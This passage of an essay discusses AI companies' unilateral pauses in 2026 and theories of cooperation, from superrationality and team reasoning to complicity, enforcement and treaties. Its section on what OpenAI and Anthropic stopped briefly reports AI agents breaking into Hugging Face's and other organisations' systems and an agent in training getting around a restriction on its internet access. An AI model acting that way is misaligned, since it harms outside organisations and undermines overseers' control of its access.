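Vitalik objects that Plan C amounts to racing. Every developer that considers itself the responsible one can use the same argument to justify accelerating. The plan may also make rivals race harder, because they can see a company speeding up but not its intention to pause later.

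### A pause that ends if nobody follows

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks Alexander has argued against the weakest version of a unilateral pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that a leading company such as OpenAI or Anthropic stop its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller-scale capabilities research. Its researchers would move to alignment and products instead of losing their jobs. If other companies didn't pause in response, the company would resume training.

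A limited pause reduces the loss in the break-even formula. If the hopeful person in the table loses 3 percentage points instead of 15, the chance that others follow needs to be only about 17% for the pause to break even, down from 50%. The company also keeps earning money from its products and keeps its staff from leaving for rivals.

Irving also thinks it may be easier to persuade a company to pause than to promise to pause if others do. A company that pauses alone can define the pause to suit its own teams and adapt the definition later as others join. A conditional promise requires the company to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing, which companies tend not to do.

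But a similar difficulty arises at the end of Irving's pause. If a rival cut its training by a third, or announced a pause that nobody can check, the company would have to decide whether this counts as following. A fixed end date would help, since the company would resume unless it had good evidence that rivals were following. But a fixed date also gives rivals a reason to wait for the pause to end, at least if they would rather gain ground on the company than slow down too. A limited pause is therefore most promising when rivals want joint restraint and mainly lack confidence in each other.

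In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) recommends much the same approach for countries. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. His plan depends less on China's immediate response than on whether a pause would make an agreement more likely. Gorbachev's pause is a discouraging precedent, though Chinese leaders today may see their interests differently than American leaders did in 1985.

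### Amodei's race to the top

Dario Amodei wants Anthropic to influence other companies by showing that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, so that companies compete on safety. He calls this a *race to the top*. It requires Anthropic to be successful enough for others to copy, so it is a reason to keep building AI instead of stopping.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi quotes Amodei's example from recruiting. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down why. He says once a few candidates do this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

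Restraint could spread even among selfish companies, because it benefits the company that practices it. If a safety measure costs a company 2 million dollars a year and helps it attract researchers worth 5 million, the company has reason to adopt it whether or not its rivals do. Measures that spread this way will tend to be cheap. A company that slows down by a year might lose more researchers than it attracts, since many want to work on the most advanced models.

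There is some evidence of imitation. Anthropic published a policy linking stronger models to stricter safeguards in September 2023, OpenAI published one that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. CA23, who is mostly critical of Anthropic, grants that the company has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. However, the same governments and outside researchers were asking all three companies for such policies at the time.

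A clearer case came in September 2026, when Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with roughly the same access as employees. OpenAI soon promised the same. Zvi considers both promises excellent but reports that neither company has given evaluators the full access it described, partly because each has trade secrets to protect.

Zvi's main objection is that Anthropic, to lead on safety, also races to build superintelligence, which encourages its rivals to do both. If the safety standard at "the top" is still too low, the extra speed may do more harm than the better practices do good. He adds that a company could set an example from second place.

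Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slower pace. This gives competitors a reason to distrust the example. The leader keeps its position if everyone slows down, so rivals can't easily tell real alarm from a wish to stay in front. Marcus had been harsher in June, when Anthropic wrote about keeping the option of a pause. In *No, Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI development*, he called this "cost-free" rhetoric because the company planned to carry on. Anthropic's later delay at least answers the complaint that it had only talked.

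### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

OpenAI paused some of its work more than once in 2026. In July, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on models it was preparing to release. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. In September, after an agent in a training run got around a restriction on its internet access, the company stopped that run and paused other training, evaluation and use of tools for its most capable models.

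OpenAI gave no end date for the September pause, but by 19 November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Zvi's *AI #195*. Google had also released two new models by then, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. These releases are weak evidence that no other company followed OpenAI in pausing, because a company can release a model it trained earlier while its current training is on hold.

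Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. In the passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he says that the company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model, and that no incident prompted the decision. He considers six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

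Smaller-scale research continued. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic also adopted an experimental rule to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help make later models more capable.

Lifland estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate is low because research continues during the delay, and later training can make up most of the lost time. He expects the 14-day rule to have a larger effect. If Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid acceleration, he estimates that it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of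 nearly all office work by about four weeks.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training schedule, and that Anthropic alone will decide when its security is good enough to begin. The company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its share sale, filed on 26 October. A false statement there could have had legal consequences, which makes the delay more believable. But because of that filing, rivals could have known about the delay for a month before Amodei's essay, so the essay's date is a poor starting point for measuring their response.

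OpenAI's leaders published their own statement a few hours after that essay. According to UA.News, they proposed flexible limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, but the outlet doesn't mention a matching delay. A company could hardly have worked out such a proposal in a few hours, so most of it was probably ready before the essay appeared. As of early December, no rival appears to have announced a delay in response to Anthropic's.

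The order of events allows several explanations. Amodei called for a slower pace on 12 September, OpenAI paused later that month, and Anthropic had decided on its own delay by late October. OpenAI might have been responding to Amodei, and Anthropic to OpenAI, or both might have been responding to the same frightening events that summer. Anthropic's models had also broken into other organisations' systems during tests, and in August the company had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Both companies faced a growing threat of regulation, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

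Better evidence would come from a rival's records of what it had planned before it learned of a pause. A repeated pattern would also help, for example if one company slowed each time another paused and sped up each time the other resumed. With two companies and a few overlapping pauses in four months, no such pattern could have emerged yet.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic before his stock options vested. On 8 September he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build a superintelligence that could improve itself. His posts drew more than 100 million views, according to Kim in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*.

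Coxon had seen both companies from the inside and gave up money to leave, so readers had more reason to believe him than someone who risked nothing. His work was probably replaceable, so any large effect of his departure must have come through the publicity. Four days after Coxon's post, Amodei published a call for a slower pace, which rivals quickly endorsed.

Amodei may have decided to write the essay well before then. The first reason he gives is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. Zvi, in *The Curve Bends You*, attributes the change of mood among AI workers and politicians to Coxon, the attack on Hugging Face and other events together. Coxon's posts might have spread so widely because the attack had already alarmed people. If so, the same resignation a year earlier might have gone almost unnoticed.

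Earlier resignations support this suspicion. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and was prepared to lose most of his family's wealth rather than sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Jan Leike, who had helped lead its work on controlling superintelligence, resigned that May and said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". After a public outcry, OpenAI stopped enforcing such agreements, but neither it nor its rivals slowed down. Someone deciding whether to quit would probably overestimate the chance of starting a slowdown if they considered only Coxon's case.

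## Reasons to cooperate that do not depend on changing the outcome

Suppose an engineer is sure that resigning would cost her money, that her employer would replace her at once, and that nobody would follow her example. Both the cost reading and the futility reading then apply to her. She may still have a reason to resign, just as a company may have a reason to pause even if it expects its rivals to ignore it. Philosophers and economists have proposed several such reasons, which depend to varying degrees on what other actors will do.

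### If rational players choose alike

In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) describes a prisoner's dilemma that he ran by letter in 1983 with twenty friends, who had to decide without consulting one another. Each friend made a single choice, which applied to their pairings with all nineteen others. The payoffs from each pairing were $5, $3, $1 and $0, as in the opening example, so each friend would get $57 if all twenty cooperated and $19 if all twenty defected.

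Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, hoped the players would all cooperate. They were rational, knew that the others were too, and faced the same situation. If reasoning leads to one answer, he argued, they will all reach it, just as two schoolchildren at opposite ends of the country will both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13. Either everyone then cooperates and gets $57, or everyone defects and gets $19, and each player prefers $57. He calls players *superrational* if they reason like this and count on one another to do so. He knew that this sounded like voodoo, but he didn't think that one player's choice would affect anyone else's. A child who corrects a mistake in her division changes what she expects the other children's answers to be, but she doesn't change the answers they have already sealed in envelopes.

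Fourteen friends defected and received $43 each, while six cooperated and received $15 each. At least three of the cooperators had reasons that Hofstadter considered wrong or irrelevant. One tossed a coin, one didn't want to go on record as a defector, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would rather have bought the Brooklyn Bridge than sold it. Robert Axelrod, who ran the tournaments that tit for tat won, saw no reason to cooperate in a single round.

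Hofstadter then offered the readers of *Scientific American* a lottery whose prize was a million dollars divided by the total number of entries. Anyone could claim any number of entries on one postcard. He guessed that about 10,000 people would think about it carefully. If each of them had rolled a die with 6,667 sides and submitted one entry only if a particular side came up, the expected prize would have been nearly $520,000. More than 2,000 people wrote in, and 14 of them claimed a googolplex of entries, a number far too long to write out, so the prize was effectively zero.

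These results show that Hofstadter's friends and readers weren't superrational, which doesn't refute his view of what reason requires. But his argument has a weak step, because someone who accepts the dominance argument can agree that all rational players will reach the same answer and still insist that the answer is to defect. Each player would then get $19 and wish that they had all cooperated, but anyone who had cooperated alone would have got nothing.

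### The prisoner's dilemma as a Newcomb problem

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, traces this disagreement to a more general one about rational choice. In Newcomb's problem, you get an opaque box and can also take a clear box that contains $1,000. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor expected you to leave the $1,000, and nothing otherwise. Your choice can't change what is in the opaque box.

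In Lewis's version of the prisoner's dilemma, each of two prisoners can take or leave $1,000, and each gets $1 million if the other leaves his thousand. If the prisoners think alike, each one's choice is a kind of prediction of the other's. Lewis calculates that the two conceptions of rationality conflict once a prisoner thinks this prediction is more than 50.05% reliable. The threshold is so low because the thousand is small compared with the million.

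*Evidential decision theory* recommends the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Leaving the thousand is good news because it suggests that a like-minded prisoner is leaving his. *Causal decision theory* considers only what the act causes, so it recommends taking the thousand, which makes a prisoner $1,000 richer whatever the other does. Lewis would take it no matter how alike the two prisoners were. The usual objection is that people who leave the thousand tend to become millionaires. Lewis replies in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that the million is either there or not, whatever he does, so he never had a choice about getting it.

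For evidential reasoning to favor taking care, the two companies in the opening example need to resemble each other much more closely than Lewis's prisoners do. Suppose A thinks B will make the same choice with probability m. The evidential expected payoff is 3m for taking care and m + 5(1 − m), or 5 − 4m, for rushing. Taking care is better if m is above 5/7, or about 71%.

| Chance that B chooses as A does | A takes care | A rushes |
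|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 3 |
| 60% | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 80% | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 100% | 3 | 1 |

Two of Hofstadter's friends picked at random would have made the same choice only about 56% of the time, even though he had told them all how alike they were.

A much weaker correlation can be enough in a large group. In the lake example, a factory loses 3 by installing a filter and gains 1 from each filter another factory installs. With nine other factories, for installing to be worthwhile, its own choice must raise the chance that each of them installs a filter by more than 33 percentage points. With 999 others, if each filter is still worth 1 to everyone, an increase of about 0.3 points is enough. Evidential reasons to cooperate can therefore be strongest in the groups where one member has the least causal influence.

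However, the correlation has to remain after the actor accounts for everything it already knows. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued in the 1980s that an act usually gives evidence about other things by revealing the agent's motives, which the agent can often discover before acting. If a company already knows that it is unusually worried about accidents, it learns very little more about its rival from its own decision to take care. I find this objection hard to answer for ordinary rivals, because both can mostly see in advance what they have in common.

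It is weaker against perfect doubles. Leslie (1991) imagines a universe with two matching halves, in which a person who throws a stone at a bird can be certain his double is throwing one too. He says the thrower "quasi-causes" the second throw, which he considers as good as causing it if the aim is to kill the second bird. Lewis allows that a replica could be a pattern of bits in a computer, so two copies of one program might come closer to this case than any two companies could.

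Correlated choice is a reason to cooperate only when an actor is uncertain what the others will choose. If A knows that B is rushing, or knows that B is taking care, A's own choice is no longer evidence about B's, and both theories recommend rushing.

The argument can apply to groups as well as individuals. Hofstadter applied it to the United States and the Soviet Union, which he thought were too blind to see how similar their positions were. Two organisations can make similar decisions because they read the same evidence and hire from the same universities. But a government's decision may depend on an election or on who attends a meeting, which makes it a poor guide to what another government will do.

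### Asking what we should do

Suppose two companies must each choose a technical standard without talking to each other. If both choose X, each gets 10. If both choose Y, each gets 1. If they choose differently, neither gets anything. Almost anyone would choose X, but standard game theory has trouble explaining why. Both choosing Y is also an equilibrium, and X is the better choice only if the other company is likely enough to choose it too, which is hard to judge because that company faces the same question.

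The economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach thought that people solve this problem by asking "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?" In *team reasoning*, each member works out which combination of choices would be best for the group and then does her part in it. "Collective Intentions and Team Agency", a 2007 article by the philosopher Natalie Gold and Sugden, sets out the steps. If each of us identifies with the group and wants its goal achieved, and one combination of actions would achieve it best, then each of us should do her part.

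In the prisoner's dilemma, the two companies get the best combined result when both take care, so team reasoners take care. They are evaluating a plan for both companies, so they don't first calculate how much their own restraint will add.

A company that doesn't already think of itself and its rival as "we" can ask why it should start. Bacharach's answer was mainly psychological. He thought people tend to identify with a group when they notice its members share an interest and need one another to achieve it. That may explain why people cooperate, but it doesn't show that someone who asks only "What should I do?" is making a mistake.

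Bacharach also considered what a team should do if some members may fail to follow the plan. In the altered game from the beginning, with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and −1, the companies' total is 6 if both take care, 3 if only one does and 4 if neither does. Suppose each company follows the team's plan with probability w and otherwise rushes. Compared with a plan to rush, a plan to take care raises the total by 2 if both companies follow it (probability w²) and lowers it by 1 if only one does (probability 2w(1 − w)). The plan to take care is better for the team only if w is above a half.

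If the other company is certain to rush, the best plan for the team in this game is for both to rush. With the original payoffs, a team reasoner would take care even if the other company rushed, because care by one company raises the total from 2 to 5. But that reason depends on improving the outcome, so it doesn't apply to a company whose restraint would be futile. In Sugden's stricter version of team reasoning, members are expected to do their part only if they have some assurance that the others reason the same way.

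Team reasoning suits organisations in one respect, because it already treats groups as agents. A firm can be a team of employees and also a member of a larger team of firms. But the theory doesn't determine which group an actor should reason for. An engineer who works through the weekend so that her company can release first may be applying team reasoning correctly, and so may two firms that keep their prices high at their customers' expense. People usually identify more with their own country than with humanity, so team reasoning within countries could make a race between them worse.

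### Asking what everyone should do

The economist John Roemer starts from the question "What if everyone did that?" In *How we cooperate … perhaps* (Roemer, 2015), a player asks which action she would most like all the players to take, herself included. Roemer calls this reasoning Kantian, after Immanuel Kant's principle that we should act only on rules we could will everyone to follow.

Suppose two boats fish the same lake, and each boat's hourly catch is 12 fish minus one for every hour the two boats fish in total. If each boat fishes for 4 hours, each catches 4 × (12 − 8), or 16 fish. This is an equilibrium in the ordinary sense, because neither boat can catch more by changing only its own hours. A Kantian fisher asks how long she would like both boats to fish. If each fishes for E hours, each catches E × (12 − 2E) fish, which reaches its maximum of 18 when E is 3.

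More formally, let V(E₁, E₂, …, Eₙ) be a player's payoff, with her own action listed first. In a symmetric game, where every player has the same payoff function, E\* is a *simple Kantian equilibrium* if

V(E\*, E\*, …, E\*) ≥ V(E, E, …, E) for every available action E.

In an ordinary equilibrium where everyone does E\*, no player can gain by switching alone to another action E, so V(E\*, E\*, …, E\*) ≥ V(E, E\*, …, E\*). Roemer (2017), in *A theory of cooperation with an application to market socialism*, proves that a simple Kantian equilibrium is Pareto efficient within the game if each player's payoff always rises or always falls as the others do more.

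In the opening prisoner's dilemma, if each company takes care with probability p, each expects a payoff of 1 + 3p − p². This is highest when p is 1, so Kantian companies always take care. But if a lone rusher got 10 instead of 5, the expected payoff would be 1 + 8p − 6p², and Kantian companies would each take care with probability two-thirds. Each would then expect about 3.7, more than the 3 it would get if both always took care, because each would sometimes be the only one to rush.

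Roemer distinguishes this from altruism. Two people may build a house together because each needs somewhere to live, even if neither cares whether the other has a home. His Kantian players likewise consider only their own payoffs, but they compare outcomes in which everyone acts alike. Universalising also differs from team reasoning, which can give members different jobs. In the earlier example of ten companies and a safety test, a company that compares adoption by all with adoption by none will prefer all ten to adopt, for a group total of 60. A team reasoner would notice that seven adopters are enough, for a total of 72, though the companies would still have to decide which three could skip the test.

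#### Which action everyone should take

When players differ, they may not want everyone to take the same action. In *Kantian Equilibrium*, Roemer (2010) asks instead whether any player would like all the players to change their contributions by the same percentage. If none would, he later calls the outcome a *multiplicative* Kantian equilibrium. Suppose the crews of two boats fish for 4 and 2 hours and catch 24 and 12 fish. Neither crew would like both to increase or reduce their hours by the same percentage, so this is a multiplicative equilibrium.

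But they disagree if both must change by the same number of *hours*. The first boat would like both to fish for half an hour less, and the second would like both to fish for half an hour more. The answer to "What if everyone did that?" depends on what counts as doing the same thing. Roemer recognises that no one description works everywhere, and uses percentages for fishers who keep their own catch and equal amounts of time for hunters who share everything equally. He thinks people naturally ask the simple question, but doesn't claim the same for these more complicated ones.

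This difficulty would matter in a slowdown between unequal companies. Requiring every company to cut its spending on new models by 20% would probably keep the leader ahead, while requiring them all to stop at the same level of capability would allow those behind to catch up. Each company could sincerely support a universal rule and still choose the version that favors it.

Roemer doesn't think everyone always has reason to act this way. He says the rational solution in a truly one-shot game is the ordinary equilibrium. Kantian choice makes sense where past experience or social convention has given people grounds to trust one another. He calls people *conditional Kantians* if they do their part only when enough others do. A strike among such people can collapse if a few workers cross the picket line, since each departure may leave too few participants for someone else to continue.

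If the other boat is certain to fish for 4 hours, a boat that fishes for 3 catches 15 instead of the 16 it would catch by fishing for 4. Roemer's conditional Kantian would stop cooperating in that case, whereas Kant thought that other people's wrongdoing doesn't release anyone from a duty. But Kant's test may not require a company to hold back alone. A company could consistently want everyone to follow the rule "take care as long as your rivals do". If all companies followed it from the start, all would take care, but the rule allows a company to rush once a rival has rushed. To show that a company should hold back alone, we would need a further reason why it may not act on that rule.

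### Refusing weapons work

Some moral arguments apply even when the other actors are certain to carry on. Williams, in *Against Utilitarianism*, gives the example of George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, and his small children suffer from the strain of his wife having to work. An older chemist offers to get him a well-paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George opposes chemical weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to somebody without such scruples, who will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

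George's refusal leaves his family poorer and probably speeds up the research, so a *utilitarian*, who judges acts only by their effects on everyone's welfare, would tell him to take the job. Williams doubts that this is right. He thinks each person is specially responsible for what he himself does, rather than what other people do, and that utilitarianism leaves this out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* describes much of his work as an attempt to keep moral theory from alienating people from their deepest values and projects. If George took the job, he would spend his working life on something he believes nobody should do, because of what someone else would otherwise do.

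Williams argues that the obvious objection, that George is being squeamish and keeping his own hands clean at the expense of future victims, adds no new consideration. To accept it, George would have to see his feelings as a utilitarian would, as one man's discomfort to weigh against the good he could do, and whether he should see them that way is the question in dispute.

I think this answers the charge of self-indulgence but leaves the victims' complaint in place. That complaint is more vivid in Williams's other example, in which a captain is about to have twenty innocent people shot and offers to release nineteen of them if a visitor, Jim, shoots one himself. The prisoners beg Jim to accept. Williams is more willing to accept the utilitarian answer here than in George's case, though he denies that it is obvious. So special responsibility for one's own acts can be a real reason without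 outweighing every loss to others. Its strength in George's case should depend partly on how many people his rival's extra zeal would kill, which Williams doesn't specify.

The argument applies best to individuals, because it depends on having a life and convictions of one's own. A company doesn't have those in the same way, though its founders and employees do. It may also have promised not to do certain work. Political leaders are in a harder position. In his 1919 lecture "Politics as a Vocation", the sociologist Max Weber contrasted people who act purely on conviction with those who take responsibility for the foreseeable results of their actions. A president who refuses to build a weapon that a hostile state is certain to build may keep a clear conscience, but the citizens would bear most of the risk.

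### Taking part in a collective harm

In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz considers the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945, which killed tens of thousands of people. About 8,000 airmen took part. The firestorm would have destroyed the city without any one of them, so each could say he had made no difference.

Kutz thinks the airmen are still accountable. Under his *complicity principle*, anyone who intentionally takes part in a group's wrong, or in a harm it causes, is accountable for what the group does, regardless of how much difference they make. Each airman intended his flight as part of a joint operation, and Kutz thinks this intention connects the airman to the result.

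*Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, a post on Peter Levine's blog, contrasts the airmen with someone who was at home in Iowa at the time. The airmen owe the dead regret, remembrance and self-scrutiny, and perhaps active support for peace with Germany afterwards, which the person in Iowa does not. There would be something morally wrong with an airman who said he didn't care what had happened because he hadn't affected the number killed.

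These demands concern something already done, but they also bear on what to do next. If an engineer can foresee that she will share responsibility for what her company is about to do, she has a reason to stay out of it, even if somebody else will take her place. Under Kutz's principle, she would be accountable for taking part, but the principle doesn't determine whether that outweighs a real chance to do good by staying, for example by making the product safer.

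One objection is that Kutz doesn't need the airmen's intentions to explain their responsibility. If two people shoot a third at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, neither shot made a difference to whether he died, but it would be odd to say neither shooter caused his death. Perhaps the airmen are responsible simply because they helped to cause the fire.

Whether complicity depends on shared intentions or on causal involvement affects who counts as complicit in a race. An engineer intends her work as part of her company's project, so she is accountable for it on either view. Rival companies don't intend to race together, and each would be glad if the others stopped. They seem more like drivers whose separate journeys pollute a city than like the crews of a bombing raid. If complicity requires shared intentions, a company may be accountable only for its own conduct, but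 if causal involvement is enough, it may also share responsibility for a disaster that the race as a whole made more likely.

*Complicity and Conditions of Agency* offers a third basis. A person can be complicit because her professional role depends on the principles of the organisation she works for. This would cover an employee who privately rejects her company's aims and works there only for the salary, because she still acts in a role that those aims define.

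Complicity can also extend to firms and states, and international law already holds a state responsible if it knowingly helps another commit certain wrongs. Unlike correlated choice or conditional Kantian reasoning, the argument from complicity doesn't weaken when the others are known to be going ahead, because a person can be complicit only in something that happens. But it holds only if the collective project is wrong. An engineer who believes that her company's success will keep a more dangerous rival from winning won't regard herself as an accomplice, and she can't use Kutz's principle to determine whether she is right about the rival.

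## Rules and agreements that make cooperation pay

Some people will cooperate at a loss, but a group can't count on all its members to do so. It may do better to make defection less profitable. In the lake example, each of ten factories can install a filter that costs 4 and is worth 1 to every factory, so each is better off by 3 if it doesn't install one. If the factories agree to fine any factory without a filter slightly more than 3, installing one becomes the dominant choice. All ten then install filters, each gets 6 instead of 0, and nobody pays the fine.

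If a factory gains 3 by not installing a filter and inspectors catch only half of the factories without one, the fine must exceed 6 to deter defection. In general, p × F must exceed what the actor gains by defecting, where F is the penalty and p is the chance of receiving it. Wrongful fines raise the required fine further. If inspectors also fine one in ten of the factories with filters, installing one lowers the chance of a fine from 50% to 10%, so the fine must exceed 3/0.4, or 7.5.

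A bigger fine can't always make up for weak detection, because a factory can't pay more than it owns. If the most it can pay is 5, inspectors have to catch more than 60% of defectors. This problem is much worse in a race for a decisive technology. In the race that was a prisoner's dilemma, the prize was worth 100 and a developer gained 30 by racing, whatever its rival did. If secret racing has a one-in-ten chance of being detected, the penalty needed to deter it is more than 300, three times the prize. It may also be impossible to punish a developer that wins lasting dominance. A rule for such a race probably has to stop defectors before they win, for example by blocking a training run.

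The factories could also pay a reward of just over 3 for each filter. That would cost more than 30 if it worked, while a fine that worked would cost only the inspections. Pamela Oliver pointed out in 1980 that rewards are therefore better suited to groups that need only a few cooperators, and penalties to those that need nearly everyone.

### Penalties that people vote for

Mancur Olson called such rewards and penalties *selective incentives*, because they reach each member according to whether that member contributes. They were his explanation of how large groups manage to organise at all. American unions won compulsory membership. The American Medical Association gave its members journals and help with malpractice suits, and a doctor who joined for those also paid for the lobbying. (A rival publisher could sell the journals more cheaply without the lobbying, so this works best when the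 organisation is the only seller.)

Garrett Hardin's remedy for the overgrazed pasture was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected". His model was taxes, which people vote for although few would pay them voluntarily. A factory can consistently vote for the fine while having no filter, because a filter of its own would cost it 3, while the rule would bring it 6. For the same reason, an AI company may be sincere when it asks for regulation while continuing to race.

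The economist Thomas Schelling opened a 1973 article with ice hockey players who didn't wear helmets. One of them had told a magazine that this was foolish, that he did it because the others did, and that nobody would mind if the league required helmets. A player without a helmet sees a little better than an opponent wearing one, but that advantage disappears when everyone wears one. In 1979 the National Hockey League required helmets for new players. The rule was easy to enforce because referees can see whether a player is wearing a helmet. A rule about how companies test their products would be harder to enforce because most of that testing is hidden from outsiders.

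### Commons that the users police

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist, showed in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that people who share a resource often write and enforce the rules themselves. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade villagers to send more cows to the shared alpine pasture than they could feed over the winter. The official who enforced it kept half the fines, so he gained personally from catching offenders. At Alanya in Turkey, fishers drew lots for fishing sites and moved to the next site each day. Each fisher guarded his site for the day because an intruder would reduce his catch.

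Ostrom found that lasting arrangements tended to have clear rights to the resource, rules that users helped make, monitors who answered to the users, and only small penalties for a first offence. But her successful cases mostly involved modest numbers of people who expected to depend on the same pasture or fishery for decades, and who would suffer most of the damage if they ruined it. AI companies would bear only a small part of the damage from a disaster, so rules they wrote for themselves could suit them and still be far too lax for everyone else. The lesson from Alanya transfers better, because a company that has slowed down has a strong interest in finding out whether its rivals have too.

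### Paying to punish

People will also enforce cooperation at their own expense. In "Altruistic Punishment in Humans" (2002), Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter had 240 students play a public-goods game in groups of four, again with 20 units each per round and a return of 0.4 on each unit contributed. In six rounds the students could punish one another after seeing what everyone had given, and in six they couldn't. A punishment point cost the punisher 1 unit and the target 3. No two students were in the same group twice, so a selfish player would never have paid to punish anyone.

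More than four-fifths of the students punished someone at least once. In about three-quarters of cases, a student who had given more than average punished one who had given less. In the last round with punishment, more than three-quarters of the students gave at least 15 units, while more than half gave nothing in the last round without it.

Later experiments showed the limits of punishment. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran a similar game in 16 cities in 2008, and in some of them people also punished those who had given generously. Nikos Nikiforakis found in the same year that when players could retaliate against whoever had punished them, they punished less and cooperation broke down. Companies can retaliate against one another, so they may be less willing than Fehr and Gächter's students to punish a rival.

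Enforcement is itself a public good. Suppose an inspector for the lake costs 20. If the ten factories split the bill, each gains 6 from clean water and pays 2, so it ends up with 4 instead of 0. But each would rather let the others pay, which is called *second-order* free riding, and no factory would pay 20 alone to gain 6. The factories could fine members that don't pay for the inspector, but then somebody has to collect the fines. Governments mostly avoid this regress because they already have courts and tax collectors that serve thousands of other rules.

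If the inspector cost only 5, one factory would gain 1 by paying the whole bill, even though it would never install a filter alone. Enforcement can therefore be cheap enough for one large member to fund, even when cooperation isn't. That member may then shape the rules to suit itself, and the enforcers also have their own interests. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) propose modelling regulators as players alongside AI firms and users.

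### Promises that depend on other promises

A group may not need to punish refusal to join if nobody has to cooperate alone. Suppose each of ten factories can sign a contract to install a filter, and the contract takes effect only if all ten sign. If any other factory refuses, signing changes nothing. If the other nine sign, signing raises a factory's payoff from 0 to 6. So signing is never worse than refusing and is sometimes much better.

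Any one factory can block this contract, either because it doesn't care about clean water or because it wants to be paid for its signature. If the contract needs only seven signatures, no single factory has a veto, but free riding returns. A factory that sees seven others sign gets 7 by staying out and 4 by joining. The likely result is that seven sign and get 3 each, while the other three get 7 each.

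Several American states have passed a law of this kind, which will give their presidential electors to the winner of the national popular vote only once states with a majority of electors have joined. In 1998, the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed improving such contracts by having the organiser pay the signatories a small sum if too few people sign. This gives even someone who expects the contract to fail a reason to sign.

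*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes four schemes in which AI developers pause when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. In the loosest, they pause voluntarily under public pressure. In the second, they agree in advance to pause under certain conditions. In the third, one auditor tests the models of several developers, who all pause if any model fails. In the last, the law requires the tests and the pause. The third scheme resembles the factories' contract because a developer that pauses knows the others have promised to pause too. The developers still need a reason to keep that promise. Companies can normally rely on the courts to enforce such agreements, but states can't.

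### Treaties that have to enforce themselves

No world government exists to make countries join a treaty or stay in it. The economist Scott Barrett, whose threshold experiments came up earlier, argued in the 1990s that a treaty must therefore be *self-enforcing*, meaning that no member should gain by leaving and no outsider should gain by joining.

Suppose the ten factories are countries, and treaty members do whatever is best for them jointly. Five members gain by installing filters, since each pays 4 and gets 5. Four would only break even, so assume they would stop installing them. If one of the five leaves, the treaty collapses and its payoff falls from 1 to 0, so it stays. But if a sixth country joined, it could get 5 instead of 2 by leaving, because the other five would still install filters. The treaty therefore settles at five members and achieves half of the possible gain.

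Barrett's more discouraging result is that such treaties can achieve a smaller share of the possible gain when more is at stake. If each filter is worth 2 to every country instead of 1, the treaty benefits its members once three have joined, so membership settles at three. The possible gain rises from 60 to 160, but the share the treaty achieves falls from 50% to 30%.

A trade penalty can change this. Suppose members refuse to trade with outsiders, so that each outsider loses 0.5 for every member and the members lose nothing. Once seven countries have joined, an outsider saves 3 by having no filter but loses 3.5 in trade, so it joins too. With only five members, it would lose 2.5 and stay out. The treaty is now a stag hunt, and the difficulty is getting enough countries to join at the start.

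The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It took effect only after at least 11 parties responsible for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. Members then had to stop trading the chemicals with non-members, and later products containing them, such as refrigerators. Barrett stresses that the threat of these trade bans was credible because they kept production from moving to countries outside the treaty. From 1990, rich members paid poorer ones for the extra costs of complying. By 2009, every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol.

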